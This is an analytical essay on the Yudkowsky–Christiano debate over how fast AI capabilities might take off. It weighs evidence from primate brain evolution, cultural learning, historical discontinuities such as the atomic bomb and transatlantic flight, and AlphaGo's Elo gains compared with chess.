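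Christiano went further and argued that even in physical competition, the benefits of a better brain don't arrive late. He expected a human brain, once adapted to an elephant's body, to beat an ordinary elephant without using tools, because humans are good at planning and controlling movement, though he admitted he was a little scared to ask zoologists. Yudkowsky called this a strange viewpoint and wondered whether their disagreement depended on it. Christiano thought the question was relevant to whether AGI resembles other machine learning. If he was wrong, the brain of a good factory robot might have little in common with the brain of a good researcher, but that alone would not persuade him of a fast takeoff.

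Christiano conceded that a single species came to dominate, much as a single project does in Yudkowsky's picture, and that its nearest rivals were tens of millions of years behind. But companies, unlike species, can raise money and hire one another's best people, and he expected large coalitions to beat small ones.

### Elephants, dinosaurs and birds

On 21 September, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky discussed whether humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in the size of their brains or in how those brains work. A bigger brain corresponds to scaling in AI, and a better-organised one to a new algorithm. When Cotra asked what it would mean for AI if the difference were mostly size, Yudkowsky said that would be "a pretty different world", in which intelligence was less dangerous by default because making brains bigger predictably brought more of the same returns.

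He did not think that world was ours. Elephant brains weigh three or four times as much as human ones. If extra brain were enough, large animals should have become intelligent first, since it is relatively less of a burden on a big body, and large dinosaurs should have done so long before hominids. He inferred that hominids had better algorithms, which made extra brain worthwhile. *New report*, his earlier announcement of his paper *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, attributes most of the difference between modern humans and *Australopithecus*, an early ape-like relative, to improved "software".

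Christiano guessed that the difference was mainly in brain size or the number of neurons. He answered that elephants have big brains mostly to operate big bodies, and Cotra pointed out that they have fewer synapses, the connections between neurons. Yudkowsky thought this made the puzzle worse, because an elephant already has a big head without the dangerous childbirth that humans face, so adding synapses should have had few drawbacks. Christiano then brought up birds, which get a lot of intelligence out of small brains. He argued that primates could evidently have had more efficient brains too but did not evolve them, so the fact that an animal could support an improvement does not mean that evolution would produce it. Each man thought he had shown that the other's position led to an absurd conclusion.

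Brain size also seemed to grow faster in birds and primates than in other animals. Christiano took this to mean that whatever made bigger brains worthwhile appeared long before humans split from chimpanzees. He thought elephants might have evolved into a "smartelephant" within 100 million years if primates had not become smart first.

Cotra then noticed that Yudkowsky had argued for new algorithms between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet between chimpanzees and humans. He replied that the latter was "not mandated by the model the same way." He had just said that 95 per cent of what hominids had and dinosaurs lacked should already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. He still expected many changes to brain circuitry since then, but less firmly.

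The concession weakens the argument Yudkowsky had made a week earlier. The remaining 5 per cent could be the piece that makes everything else work, as he believed, or a modest continuation of earlier changes in primates. The two men tried to settle this by counting changes. Christiano would accept a recent change as large as a new type of language-model design, provided there were about ten like it further back. Yudkowsky asked about 27 recent changes and 243 earlier ones. Christiano said "sure", but soon added that 27 was not plausible, and Yudkowsky said he was confused again about where they disagreed.

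### Differences between people

Christiano had another reason for emphasising size. He extrapolated from the effect of brain size among people and put chimpanzees about four standard deviations below the human average, which corresponds to an IQ of 40 (one standard deviation is 15 IQ points). He thought this was about right, allowing for some modest adaptations to culture. Yudkowsky called the comparison "pretty blatantly false" and objected that most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage and so are not scaled-down humans.

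Christiano did not show his calculation, but we can check it roughly. Human brains average about 1,350 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of around 135, and chimpanzee brains average about 390. In a 2015 review of many studies, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. If each extra cubic centimetre adds the same amount of IQ, the species differ by 960/135 ≈ 7.1 standard deviations of brain size, which predicts a difference of 7.1 × 0.24 ≈ 1.7 standard deviations of IQ. If each extra per cent of volume adds the same amount instead, they differ by ln(1,350/390)/0.1 ≈ 12.4 standard deviations of brain size, which predicts about 3 of IQ.

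By these estimates, chimpanzees would have an IQ of 74 or 55. Yet most adults with an IQ of 55 can hold a conversation, and no chimpanzee can. Either the pattern among people is a poor guide to the gap between species, or something besides brain size changed. On Christiano's account, language would have to be one of the modest adaptations.

Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from human variation. He said that Steve Jobs, with billions of dollars to offer, could not find anyone 90 per cent as good as himself to take over Apple, and that the twentieth century produced nobody 90 per cent as good as the mathematician John von Neumann. Yudkowsky had also spent years writing essays meant to help create more people like himself, and he considered this largely a failure. He argued that because billions of humans share nearly the same brain design, a consistent gradualist should expect the best of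 them to have many near-equals. If they don't, he saw even less reason to expect near-equals among a few AI projects.

Christiano said he saw no inconsistency in expecting technologies to improve as they had before and people to differ as they had before. Shulman offered a statistical explanation, that people who are extreme in several ways at once are extraordinarily rare. If three independent traits each occur in one person in 1,000, for example, only about eight people in a world of eight billion have all three. Large companies and winner-take-all markets then turn small differences in ability into huge differences in money. Karnofsky added that people who enter a field early often keep an edge over more talented latecomers. When Ngo asked for a source on Jobs's search, Yudkowsky could cite only his memory of what an acquaintance had told him.

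Shulman explains the scarcity without assuming any threshold in how minds work. From the same kind of data, he expected leaders in technology to be months to a few years ahead of their followers. A wide spread of human ability may even support Christiano's expectation that AI would move slowly through the human range on many tasks, because a steadily improving AI takes longer to get from the level of average people to that of the best when the gap is wider.

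### Neurons and genes

The participants argued about elephants largely from memory, although biologists had already counted the neurons in an elephant's brain. In 2014, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported that an African elephant had 257 billion, three times the human number. Nearly 98 per cent of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The cerebral cortex, the outer layer most closely involved in reasoning, had about a third as many neurons as a human's.

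| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 5.6 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion (in the pallium, the equivalent part of a bird's brain) |

These counts come from very few animals, but they greatly weaken Yudkowsky's elephant example. They also support what Christiano said about birds, because the macaw has more of these neurons than a monkey whose brain is four times as heavy. Herculano-Houzel also found that humans have about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of that size. A rodent brain with the same number would weigh about 35 kilograms, because larger rodent brains have larger neurons. Primates therefore had a compact way of adding neurons long before humans existed, which fits both Christiano's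 guess and Yudkowsky's concession.

Yudkowsky had also recalled that the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning, expanded twice as fast as the rest of the brain. The evidence for this depends on the measure used. Mariana Gabi and colleagues (2016) found that the prefrontal cortex contains about 8 per cent of cortical neurons in both humans and the other primates they examined. Chad Donahue and colleagues (2018) found that its share of tissue volume is about a fifth larger in humans than in chimpanzees.

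But the number of cortical neurons cannot be the whole explanation either, and how they connect must matter too. Mortensen and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the long-finned pilot whale has 37 billion cortical neurons, about twice as many as a human. Their counting method differs from Herculano-Houzel's, so the comparison is uncertain. *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species from Indonesia, had a brain about the size of a chimpanzee's, and archaeologists have found stone tools alongside its remains.

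The genetic premise is also less exact than it sounds. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 35 million single letters, and roughly half of those changes occurred in the human lineage. Most of them probably do nothing, but nobody knows how many affected the brain. Some individual genes do have large effects. ARHGAP11B arose after the split from chimpanzees, and when Michael Heide and colleagues (2020) put it into marmoset fetuses, the normally smooth cortex grew larger and began to fold. Another human-specific gene, SRGAP2C, slows synapse development. Ewoud Schmidt and colleagues (2021) found that mice with this gene had more connections within the cortex and learned a sensory task better.

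The biological evidence suggests that modest changes to an ape's brain can have very wide effects. There is little evidence that one new mechanism was responsible, and some of the known changes just produced more neurons. The evidence therefore doesn't settle whether scaling existing AI designs is enough, which is the question Yudkowsky tried to answer by appealing to human evolution.

### Culture

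Human abilities changed most during a period when brains changed little. People 200,000 years ago had brains about as large as today's, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. Yudkowsky accepted that the later steps needed no new "brainware", and gave written language and science as examples of inventions that made thinking build on itself. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, proposed that the real disagreement was over whether evolution stumbled on a core of general reasoning, or brains reached a threshold at which culture could accumulate and eventually lead to spaceships.

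Experiments suggest that culture plays an important role. Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007) tested 105 two-year-old children and 106 chimpanzees. Both groups got about 68 per cent right on problems involving space, quantities and causes, but on social tasks such as learning from others and following a gaze, the children scored 74 per cent and the chimpanzees 36 per cent. Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012) gave groups of children and animals a puzzle box with three stages, each building on the last. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached the final stage, helped by teaching and imitation, while only one of 33 chimpanzees reached it.

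A threshold in culture can still produce a sudden change. Suppose each person who knows a skill passes it on to an average of 0.95 people in the next generation. After 20 generations, the number who know it falls to 36 per cent of the original. If the average is 1.05, the number rises to 265 per cent. A small improvement in learning from others can therefore determine whether knowledge fades or accumulates, much as a small change in a reactor can determine whether the reaction dies out. The cultural explanation does not require a core of reasoning, but it is still one in which a small change can have enormous consequences, as Yudkowsky argues.

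Early humans had to become good at learning from one another before they could build up much knowledge, but language models train on a vast store of human writing while they are still poor reasoners in many ways. The models can therefore be useful well before they can keep adding to that knowledge by themselves. The closer parallel to the human threshold is when AI systems can make discoveries and pass them on to their successors without human help. Until then, human researchers can supply whatever the AI lacks, whereas chimpanzees had no such help.

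## The atomic bomb, the Wright Flyer and Bitcoin: how often do technologies jump?

Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky had to agree about past technologies before they could bet on future ones. In the 21 September log by Christiano and colleagues, he listed some that he expected AI to resemble: early computers, semiconductors, aircraft, rockets, cars, trains, factories, solar panels and genome sequencing. He understood Yudkowsky to expect AI to be like nuclear weapons. Christiano regarded nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible, a case where somebody could spend $100 billion for a chance at a decisive advantage.

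Yudkowsky had already given other examples in his commentary on "Takeoff Speeds", which he and Christiano published with their first debate. He was looking for inventions whose precursors had most of the ideas but almost none of the effect. The first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite in a squash court at the University of Chicago, was almost able to sustain a reaction an hour before it did so in 1942. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and 10 per cent of its transactions.

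Yudkowsky used these cases as counterexamples to a rule and did not base his forecast on them. He said he expected AGI to differ from earlier technologies, and that he would worry much less if it were just like coal or nuclear weapons. History mattered more to Christiano's argument, because he wanted to know how often such jumps happen.

### Innovations and industries

Yudkowsky was right about the precursors, but his examples also had small effects at first. The Chicago reactor initially ran at half a watt. Less than two years later, engineers at Hanford in Washington State started a reactor designed for 250 million watts.

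Bitcoin appeared in January 2009. In May 2010, a programmer paid 10,000 bitcoins for two pizzas worth about $40, a price that valued all the bitcoins then in existence at around $12,000. Their total value passed $1 trillion in February 2021. That is about 26 doublings in under eleven years, or one every five months on average. This growth was very fast, but anyone watching had years to notice it.

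Yudkowsky offered an explanation for why Bitcoin's precursors had so little success. E-gold, an earlier digital currency backed by gold, ran into legal trouble, and a version 10 per cent better would have been just as illegal. Bitcoin had no company behind it for prosecutors to close. One more idea therefore made Bitcoin different in kind from its precursors, though the effect took a decade to become large.

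The two men came to describe their disagreement in terms of innovations and industries. An innovation is the work of a few people. It can improve enormously in one step, and little depends on it at first. In an industry, many people compete for large rewards and progress comes in small steps. Christiano claimed that technologies turn from innovations into industries before they have large effects. He said the Wrights had few rivals because an aeroplane had to become much better before it mattered.

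Soares later restated the disagreement in these terms. In his account, Christiano thought AI's equivalent of the Wright Flyer was AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012, and that the field was now doing the slow work that leads to airliners. Yudkowsky thought the equivalent was still to come.

### The bomb by weight and by cost

Explosives are compared by their relative effectiveness, the weight of TNT needed to do the work of one unit of the explosive. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that it rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years and then, in 1945, to about 4,500. If the earlier progress was exponential, relative effectiveness doubled every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, so the bomb arrived more than 5,500 years ahead of the trend. With fuller data, AI Impacts' *Discontinuous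 progress investigation* (2015) gives about 7,000 years. If the earlier progress was linear, Grace's figures put the bomb three million years ahead.

The result is very different when cost is included. The Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. After the war, the United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that doing the same damage with ordinary bombs would have taken 220 B-29 bombers at Hiroshima and 125 at Nagasaki. The project therefore cost about $67 million for each of these 345 bomber loads. A new B-29 cost around $9 million in 2018 dollars, so buying one for every load and using it only once would have cost about a seventh as much, not counting crews and bombs. AI Impacts likewise found no clear gain in cost-effectiveness, though it called the evidence weak.

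Yudkowsky had anticipated this argument, remarking that somebody could surely draw a graph on which nuclear weapons look like business as usual, especially by dividing destruction by the whole industry's spending. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* likewise objected to choosing the measure and the time window to fit a story.

The jump comes later if cost is counted, but it still happens. At $9 million a load, the project would have paid for itself by about the fifteenth bomb if further bombs had been free. They weren't free, but Christiano himself thought that a few more years and a few tens of billions of dollars more would have brought a significant improvement per dollar. By the mid-1950s, the US government was relying on nuclear weapons partly because they were cheaper than large armies. A decade is very short compared with the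 thousand years of gunpowder and TNT, but it would give people considerable warning.

Christiano also tried to fit the bomb to his rule about competition, saying it was no coincidence that the bomb came from a country outspending nearly everyone else on weapons. He then corrected himself, saying that the United States accounted for only about 35 per cent of world spending on munitions, and the Manhattan Project for a couple of per cent of the total. The correction supports Yudkowsky's earlier argument that decisive prototypes come from small parts of big fields.

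### Flight before and after 1903

On 17 December 1903, the Wrights' longest flight covered 852 feet (260 metres). Otto Lilienthal had glided about 250 metres in the 1890s, and Samuel Langley's unmanned, steam-powered model had flown more than a kilometre in 1896. The Flyer was therefore no advance in distance, but it was the first aeroplane to carry a pilot in controlled, powered flight, which was a sudden jump when measured as a yes-or-no achievement.

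Airspeed records after 1903 look fairly smooth. AI Impacts examined them up to 1976 and found one jump of more than ten years' progress at the previous rate, when the Fairey Delta 2, a British jet, set a record 19 years ahead of the trend in 1956. Yet the speed record for crossing the Atlantic jumped by 351 years' progress in 1919, when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight. They took about 16 hours and were roughly four times as fast as the best liner.

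Aircraft had been improving for years before 1919 and did not suddenly get faster that year, but, as Grace explains, they could not compete with ships until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. At its top speed of 30 miles an hour, the Flyer would have been only about six years ahead of the liners if it had been able to cross. Going from 852 feet to 1,600 miles takes about 13 doublings of range, or one every 14 months between 1903 and 1919. The Atlantic record showed none of this progress until the last doubling.

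The first intercontinental missile produced a similar jump in 1957. A missile that coasts most of the way has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to cross an ocean, so its first crossing was bound to be faster than any aeroplane's. Grace points out that someone who followed the improvement of rockets could have predicted the jump. A steadily improving technology can suddenly overturn an established record, as Yudkowsky said, but a forecaster can predict this by extending the right trend, as Christiano recommends.

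### Are there secrets left?

Yudkowsky thought that the gradual view depended on the strange assumption that there are no valuable "secrets", as Peter Thiel calls them, about AGI. In the world of "Takeoff Speeds", Yudkowsky wrote, none can exist because everyone already knows which path leads to AGI and has invested in it. He compared this to a fictional world he had invented, where investors have vaccine factories ready before a pandemic begins. He allowed that chipmaking came close, with its many competitors and steady gains, but noted that even there the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was ahead of the others.

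In the forecasting discussion published by Christiano, Ngo and colleagues, Bensinger offered two possible explanations of the Wrights' success: they knew a secret, or everybody knew roughly where to look but also knew that success would not make them rich. Christiano's answer lay between the two. He said the Wrights "knew a bit of stuff", but that it usually takes a great deal of knowledge to make something valuable, and that larger rewards attract more people to look for it. He was therefore assuming that the remaining secrets are small, which is weaker than assuming there are none. Yudkowsky replied that "a lot of work" might mean work by 20 or 200 people, and did not imply that several companies would each spend $10 billion first.

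One reader of the discussion thought the Wrights did have an important insight, which was that the hard part was learning to fly without dying. They therefore practised by flying an engineless aircraft on a tether, like a kite. The same reader explained why the first atomic bombs worked so well and the first steam engines so badly. Physicists could calculate a bomb's maximum yield before anyone built one, whereas Thomas Savery's steam engine of 1698 came 126 years before Sadi Carnot's theory of heat engines. AI in 2021 looked more like steam, since nobody could calculate from a design what the finished system could do. That is a reason to expect poor first versions, though it also makes surprises harder to rule out.

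Bensinger doubted that the history of other technologies bears on AI, and used the atomic bomb to explain why. He imagined an alien announcing in 1800 that totally new physics will allow bombs able to destroy cities. How much more such a bomb could destroy would depend on the physics, he said. Shah still preferred to start from a frequency. He arrived at 5 per cent by supposing that one in 20 comparable technologies had made such a jump, and he would revise the figure as he learned more. He thought "totally new physics" would be a good reason to raise it, but he knew of nothing comparable in AI. Ngo added that history is also evidence about people, who rarely make great leaps of insight and often exaggerate how different a new technology is.

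Karnofsky told Bensinger that he did not see how to give this jump more than a 5 per cent chance, on the grounds that it depended on unknown facts, without giving as much to countless startups that promise to revolutionise their industries. Thiel had invested in many companies with bold plans for physical products, and Karnofsky did not think any had come close to its original vision. Bensinger's reason for treating general intelligence differently was that humans had already used it to take over the world, so his case again depends on human evolution.

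### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts, a research group founded by people from MIRI and the University of California, Berkeley, had spent years collecting the evidence that Shah's method requires. It gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt change from sources including questions on Facebook and Quora (AI Impacts, 2019). It also offered $50 to $500 for strong examples, according to Discover. The researchers then looked for data and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas.

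They called a jump above the earlier trend a discontinuity and measured it in years of progress at the old rate. In their example, a technology that has been improving by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That gain would normally take 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They counted discontinuities of more than ten years. They called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from a well-defined trend. Ten events produced discontinuities that were both large and robust.

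| Event | Measure | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
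| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | over 100 |
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 |

Only the bomb and the superconductor in this list depended on surprising new physics. Nuclear fission had been known for less than seven years when the bomb was first tested, and until 1986 physicists believed that theory ruled out superconductors at more than about 30 degrees above absolute zero. Several of the others came from spending a lot of money on one feature. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it never filled its holds and lost money for years.

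Discontinuities were also much more common in features than in overall performance. The 16 trends that tracked a feature of some product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. The six trends that tracked how well a product did its main job had two discontinuities in total, neither of them large. Christiano would expect this if people work hardest on the measures they care about, but six trends are very few, and Grace had not yet tested whether effort was the reason.

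### What base rate this gives

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts calls this a loose upper bound, because it had picked trends that seemed likely to jump. But it examined only part of some trends' histories, and Grace says the team found many discontinuities where they were not particularly looking for them.

The 32 per cent also covers each trend's whole history, sometimes thousands of years, whereas forecasters of AI want to know about one stretch of the curve, around human level. A better figure for them is the share of all progress that came in large, robust discontinuities, which averaged 14 per cent across the trends. A given level of performance therefore had about a one in seven chance of arriving in such a jump, and a lower chance after allowing for how the trends were selected. Nobody has measured how much lower, but Shah's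 5 per cent is a reasonable guess.

A reader of the forecasting discussion objected that 5 per cent was too low. He had looked through the histories of 50 technologies, which he considered a random enough sample, and judged that 12 of them, or 24 per cent, plausibly contained a big discontinuity. Shah thought this was a fair estimate for a technology's whole history but too high for one particular moment in a field where people had already worked for 60 years. Of the 12 cases, Shah accepted nuclear weapons, printing and spaceflight, leaned towards accepting rockets and aluminium, and doubted that the rest were relevant to AI. Including the two he leaned towards, that makes five of the 50 technologies, or 10 per cent.

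These rates are for jumps of a century or more, but Yudkowsky could be right about AI without a jump that large. In a field that changes as fast as AI, even five years of progress arriving at once could surprise people and leave them no time to respond. The survey did not count jumps of less than ten years, so it did not count AlexNet, which was only a few years ahead of a very short trend. Yet within a few years, most image recognition researchers had switched to AlexNet's methods.

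## AlphaGo and AlphaZero: was Go a break in the trend?

Yudkowsky and Christiano examined Go more closely than any other case within AI. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, became the first to beat a professional at the full-sized game. Two years later its successor played far better than any human. Yudkowsky counted this among the events that had caught gradualists unprepared. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the jump and tried to measure it. He first estimated that DeepMind was about five years ahead of the trend, but after correcting this estimate, his best guess was ten years.

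### How the programs worked

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves, and players can't judge who is ahead by counting pieces, as they roughly can in chess. From 2006 the best programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, finishes the game many times from each branch with quick, partly random moves, and spends more time on the branches that win most often. These programs reached the level of a strong amateur. Before AlphaGo, according to the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo*, top professionals could give the best programs three free stones at the start and still win.

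AlphaGo added two neural networks to the search. The policy network proposed moves that a strong player might make, so the search could ignore most others. The value network estimated who would win from a given position, and the program combined this estimate with the results of the quick games. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict human experts' moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. The value network learned from self-play games which positions tended to lead to a win.

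*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, October 2017) described AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and learned without any human games. A single network proposed moves and estimated who would win. Before each move, a search guided by this network ran 1,600 simulations and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. DeepMind then trained the network to propose the moves the search had found and to predict who won each game. The improved network made the next search stronger, which gave the network better moves to learn from. DeepMind also removed the quick games and the hand-written descriptions of Go patterns.

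| Program | Elo rating | Chips used in play | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | 176 GPUs | Beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs | Won 60 online games against professionals in January 2017; beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0 in May 2017 |
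| AlphaGo Zero | 5,185 | 4 TPUs | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |

GPUs are graphics chips, and TPUs are Google's own chips for neural networks. Fan Hui won two of five fast informal games against AlphaGo Fan. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 after three days. The table lists a larger version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days.

AlphaZero is a different program, which DeepMind announced in December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how the same method, given only the rules, learned chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go.

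### Christiano's calculation

Elo ratings measure players' relative strength from their game results. A player rated *d* points above an opponent is expected to win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the games between them. That is about three games in four for a 200-point lead and ten in eleven for a 400-point lead.

Christiano took the earlier trend from a report published by MIRI, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013). *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* found that improvements in fields like Go tend to be incremental and form a fairly smooth curve over the years. In the 21 September log, Christiano put earlier progress in Go at about 200 Elo points a year. He cited the AlphaGo Zero paper, though he often wrote "AlphaZero", and read the program's rating as about 3,200 points above that of the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that is 16 years' progress in five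 years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He subtracted at least two years for better hardware during play and some more for inflated ratings, which left seven to nine years. He later added that his overall best guess was probably ten, "a lot bigger than 5".

Christiano's starting point may have been too early. DeepMind (2017) put the 2015 version of Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, at about 1,900 points, roughly 3,200 below AlphaGo Zero. If this was his baseline, the 16 years' worth of progress took two years, and the lead before his adjustments was 14 years.

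The ratings are also less reliable than they look. A gap of 3,200 points implies odds of 100 million to one, so nobody can measure it by having the two programs play each other. It is a sum of smaller gaps, many of them from games between versions of the same program. A program that trains against copies of itself learns to exploit the mistakes those copies make, including ones that other opponents don't make. If each version gains 200 points against the previous one but only 100 against everybody else, the program's rating is 1,000 points too high after ten versions.

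Silver and colleagues called this "self-play bias" and included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol to tie the scale to human players. But no human games tie down the part of the scale above AlphaGo Lee, which accounts for 1,446 of the 3,200 points. DeepMind hinted at the problem in 2017, when it said that AlphaGo Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee and then had to explain that this didn't mean Master could give a top human three stones. If half of those 1,446 points are due to self-play bias, about 2,500 points remain, or 12 years' progress. Subtracting the two years since Crazy Stone and two more for hardware leaves a lead of eight years, so Christiano's ten is reasonable.

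### Stones, Elo and hindsight

Christiano had first done the calculation in "stones", and Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had found, in hindsight, a measure "that made things look predictable again". Christiano replied that the graph dated from before AlphaGo, and that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, about 230 on DeepMind's scale. That answers the charge of hindsight, but the choice of measure still matters a great deal, and Yudkowsky's preferred measure makes his case stronger.

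Measured in handicaps, Go programs were close to the best humans before AlphaGo. In 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, Crazy Stone beat a 9 dan professional, the highest rank, after receiving four handicap stones. If programs had gained one stone a year, they would have caught up by about 2017, so Christiano at first said that DeepMind had beaten the best humans only slightly ahead of schedule. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, written before AlphaGo, also described Go programs as not yet superhuman "but getting close".

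Elo ratings give a different date. Lee Sedol's 1–4 loss suggests he was about 240 points weaker than AlphaGo Lee, which puts him at around 3,500, though five games is a very small sample. In 2015, Crazy Stone was 1,600 points below him. At 200 points a year, programs would have reached his level in about 2023, seven years later than they did. The two dates differ because an extra stone is worth far more to a professional than to an amateur. Christiano conceded in his revision that he had understated how much of the gap lay below Lee Sedol.

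Yudkowsky's second objection was that nobody had predicted it. He did not recall the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that AI would soon challenge professionals and then beat the world champion a year later. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) described the win over Fan Hui as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Christiano dismissed this as DeepMind's marketing department finding an expert with a really bad forecast. But the Elo trend roughly implied a date in the early 2020s, so the experts who expected a long wait were not foolish.

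Christiano's weakest point was his uncertain memory that forecasters had given AlphaGo a 20 per cent chance against Lee Sedol. He said that he hadn't disagreed with them at the time, and had only grown nervous near the end and advised a friend to buy out of a bet. By then the surprise had mostly passed, because people already knew that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui. Yudkowsky himself said that this earlier win had been the larger shock. He asked whether Christiano was on record as having predicted AlphaGo's success. Christiano looked through his old comments but produced no such prediction in the log.

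### Lone programmers and a large laboratory

Christiano attributed the jump to earlier neglect of Go. In the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he used "pull an AlphaGo" to describe what happens when a large laboratory takes over from an individual programmer in producing a field's best program. To predict AlphaGo Zero, he would have wanted to know how progress in Go depends on spending, and he thought most reasonable assumptions would have been roughly right.

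AlphaGo had far more resources behind it than earlier Go programs. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* describes the early programs as the work of a few amateurs, and Christiano noted that one person wrote most of Zen, a leading rival of Crazy Stone. Google reportedly paid more than $500 million for DeepMind in 2014, and the first AlphaGo paper had 20 authors.

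We can estimate the cost of training from the figures Silver and colleagues gave. In the three-day run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself at 0.4 seconds a move. If a game lasts 200 moves, that comes to about 109,000 hours of play on one machine. Each machine had four TPUs, and Google charged the public $6.50 an hour for a TPU in 2018, so the run would have cost just under $3 million. The 40-day run had six times as many games and a network twice as deep, so it would have cost more than $30 million.

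The hardware used during play explains much less of AlphaGo's strength, although the Future of Life Institute's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* stresses that it was critical. In DeepMind's tests, moving AlphaGo from one machine with 8 GPUs to a network of machines with 176 added only about 250 points. The single-machine version was already about 1,000 points, or five years' progress, above Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Zero's network scored 3,055 without any search, nearly as much as the full AlphaGo Fan system.

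Network design mattered more. DeepMind trained different networks on the same games and found that replacing the older design with a residual network, a type developed for recognising images, added more than 600 points. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more. Together, the two changes equalled six years of earlier progress. Small teams could also gain from such methods. Only one or two people worked on Go at Facebook, but their program, darkforest, rose by two or three amateur ranks in a few months after they combined neural networks with tree search.

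Christiano was right that Go was neglected, but it had lacked more than money. Almost nobody had tried applying a technique that had recently succeeded elsewhere. This fits Yudkowsky's remark that AlphaGo contained very little new technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". By early 2015, researchers at DeepMind and the University of Edinburgh had separately published networks that predicted expert moves. A reader of those papers could have seen AlphaGo's main component, but would still have had to guess how strong the finished system would be.

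Neglect also can't explain every jump that deep learning produced. *Performance trends in AI* (2017) judged deep learning a discontinuous advance in image and speech recognition, which many researchers had worked on for decades.

### The same method in chess

Chess offers a better test, because programmers had been competing at it for half a century. If neglect explains the jump in Go, a similar method should have gained much less in chess. When Christiano asked what he expected the chess graph to look like, Yudkowsky guessed that progress sped up a little around Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion in 1997, then levelled off and jumped again with DeepMind's programs. He added that he had no strong opinion and couldn't remember anyone saying that the chess trend was breaking upwards.

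*Truth from zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the leading chess program, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. It scored 64 per cent of the points, equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo. Critics complained that Stockfish had played under poor conditions. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero won 155 games, drew 839 and lost 6, a lead of only about 50 Elo. The best chess programs had been gaining roughly 50 Elo a year, so AlphaZero was one or two years ahead of the trend.

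Christiano didn't yet know how much neural networks had improved ordinary chess programs, because the ranking he was using ended with the first such program to use one. In August 2020, Stockfish's volunteers had replaced much of its hand-written code for evaluating positions with a small neural network, a design Yu Nasu first created for shogi. Their tests showed a gain of about 90 rating points, which was large for a single change but much smaller than the jump in Go.

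The difference may also come from the games themselves. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* explains that Go suits the type of network used because its rules are the same everywhere on the board, depend on neighbouring points, and don't change when the board is rotated or reflected. Chess is less regular, with pieces that move across the whole board and pawns that move in only one direction. Draws also keep ratings close together at the top level of chess.

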